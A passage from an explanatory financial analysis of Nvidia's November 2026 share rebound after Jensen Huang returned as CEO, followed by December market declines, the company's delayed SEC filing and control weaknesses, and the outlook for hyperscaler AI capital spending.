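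The shares rose 31.5% to $165.05 that day, Monday 23 November, their largest daily percentage gain since 2003. The S&P 500 rose 4.73% and an index of semiconductor shares rose 14%, according to CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*. Tokyo was closed for a holiday and rebounded when it reopened on Tuesday 24 November. By 3 December the Nikkei was 9.2% above its 20 November close.

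### How much of the fall was about Huang

The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributed November's fall in US shares to circular financing, the crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains in the midterms. Huang's return largely reversed the crisis at Nvidia but left the other two causes in place, so it can be used to estimate how much the crisis affected Nvidia's own shares.

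Nvidia's shares fell by $113.71 between their October record and the last close before he returned. They regained $39.52 in the next session:

$39.52 ÷ $113.71 ≈ 35%

On this measure, worry about the company's leadership explains about a third of the fall. That estimate could be too high, because other chip shares also rebounded that day after a very bad week. Subtracting the semiconductor index's 14% gain from Nvidia's 31.5% gain leaves 17.5%, or about $22, which is a fifth of the fall.

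The second figure could easily be too low. Nvidia is a large member of the index, so the subtraction removes part of its own gain. Huang's return may also have lifted other AI companies directly, since he had become the industry's best-known salesman and Nvidia invests in many of Nvidia's own customers. CoreWeave rose 26.7% that morning, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). His return also did not remove every concern about how the company was run. A fifth to a third, or a little more, seems reasonable. At $165.05, with Huang back in charge, the shares were still 31% below their record.

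The timing of the falls in Tokyo supports the same conclusion, since three of the four in the table above came before Nvidia's board opened its investigation. Over those three days, Advantest lost a combined 36% and Tokyo Electron 23%, although both will have recovered some of that on other days. Neither company depends on who runs Nvidia in the way that Nvidia's shareholders might. Both need manufacturers to keep adding capacity, and in October investors had started to doubt that this would continue.

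Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments similarly said on the day of the rebound that Huang's return had resolved one big issue, but that investors still had to see how the rest would turn out.

### Share prices in December

The recovery partly reversed on Friday 4 December. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the quarter. The Nikkei, which had risen above 62,000 in the morning, closed down 2.7% at 59,944.73. News On Japan's *Nikkei Plunges Below 60,000 on Friday as AI Stocks Tumble* linked the fall to new doubts about whether AI would earn enough to justify the investment. Infobae's *El Nikkei cae un 2,7 % por las dudas sobre la seguridad* (2026) emphasized warnings about AI and cybersecurity, and Huang's questioning in the US Senate the day before. Tokyo Electron fell 6.91% and Advantest 5.83%.

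Nvidia fell 7.81% in New York the same day. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* attributed the fall to a report that the company's quarterly SEC filing would be late. Nvidia confirmed the delay after the market closed and disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws that could let a serious accounting error go unnoticed. It said senior managers had failed to set the right tone and had not reported relationships as company policy required. CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* added that Nvidia was reviewing whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules.

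Nvidia said it had not misstated any past accounts, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*. The revenue figures from May and August therefore stand, but investors have less reason than before to trust the company's internal checks. Nvidia's forecasts exclude China, but Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing that people had smuggled its chips there. If some sales in Taiwan were really for Chinese buyers, stricter controls resulting from the Taiwan review could reduce those sales.

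| | Close on 20 May | Close on 21 May | Close on 4 December | Change since 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $223.47 | $219.51 | $138.81 | −36.8% |
| Nikkei 225 | 59,804 | 61,684 | 59,945 | −2.8% |

Nvidia's share price needs no adjustment for a split. Its October-quarter profit of $65.3 billion, or $2.70 per share, implies about 24.2 billion shares, almost the same number as in May.

Tokyo Electron's share price is harder to compare with its May level. It closed at ¥8,536 on 4 December, according to *Tokyo Electron Aktie* (2026), which suggests the company has split its shares since May. If so, comparing that price directly with the May close would greatly exaggerate any loss. Advantest was trading at ¥24,220 during the sell-off of 20 November, as IBTimes AU's *Nikkei Plunges 5%, Wipes Out 3,000 Points* reported, and at €161.02 in Germany on 4 December, according to *Advantest Aktie*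 (2026). Both companies have a large weight in the Nikkei, but the index is only a rough substitute for a split-adjusted comparison. It had given up all of its summer rally and was within 0.3% of its level on the eve of Nvidia's May report.

### Hyperscaler spending and the outlook for 2027

Nvidia's sales suggest that the hyperscalers carried out the plans they had announced by May, which left about $198 billion a quarter to spend after March. If Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers still equaled about 29% of the four largest companies' capital spending, as in the spring, those companies' spending in the October quarter was about:

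$60.1 billion ÷ 0.29 ≈ $207 billion

The proportion may have changed, since Nvidia had a new product to sell and memory had become more expensive. But the result is close enough to the plans that a large cut in 2026 is unlikely.

In May, Kress said analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Nvidia was still preparing for growth on that scale. In November it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, and $203 billion of its supply commitments fall due in that year. Its cost of goods sold in the October quarter was about $29 billion, or $117 billion at an annual rate. The commitments for fiscal 2028 alone are therefore about 74% above that annual rate, close to the 70% growth it had forecast in August. Kress told a conference on 1 December that the company's growth plans were intact despite new US export controls and the change of leadership.

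These are only Nvidia's expectations, and its customers were still developing alternatives. Amazon introduced its own new AI chip on the day Kress spoke, and said it was seeking to raise $13 billion by selling convertible notes.

On 3 December, when Advantest rose 6.53% and Tokyo Electron 4.48%, a strategist at Daiwa Securities said investors were still unsure whether the expected spending on AI infrastructure would happen, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. Investors learned the news about OpenAI's revenue the next day.
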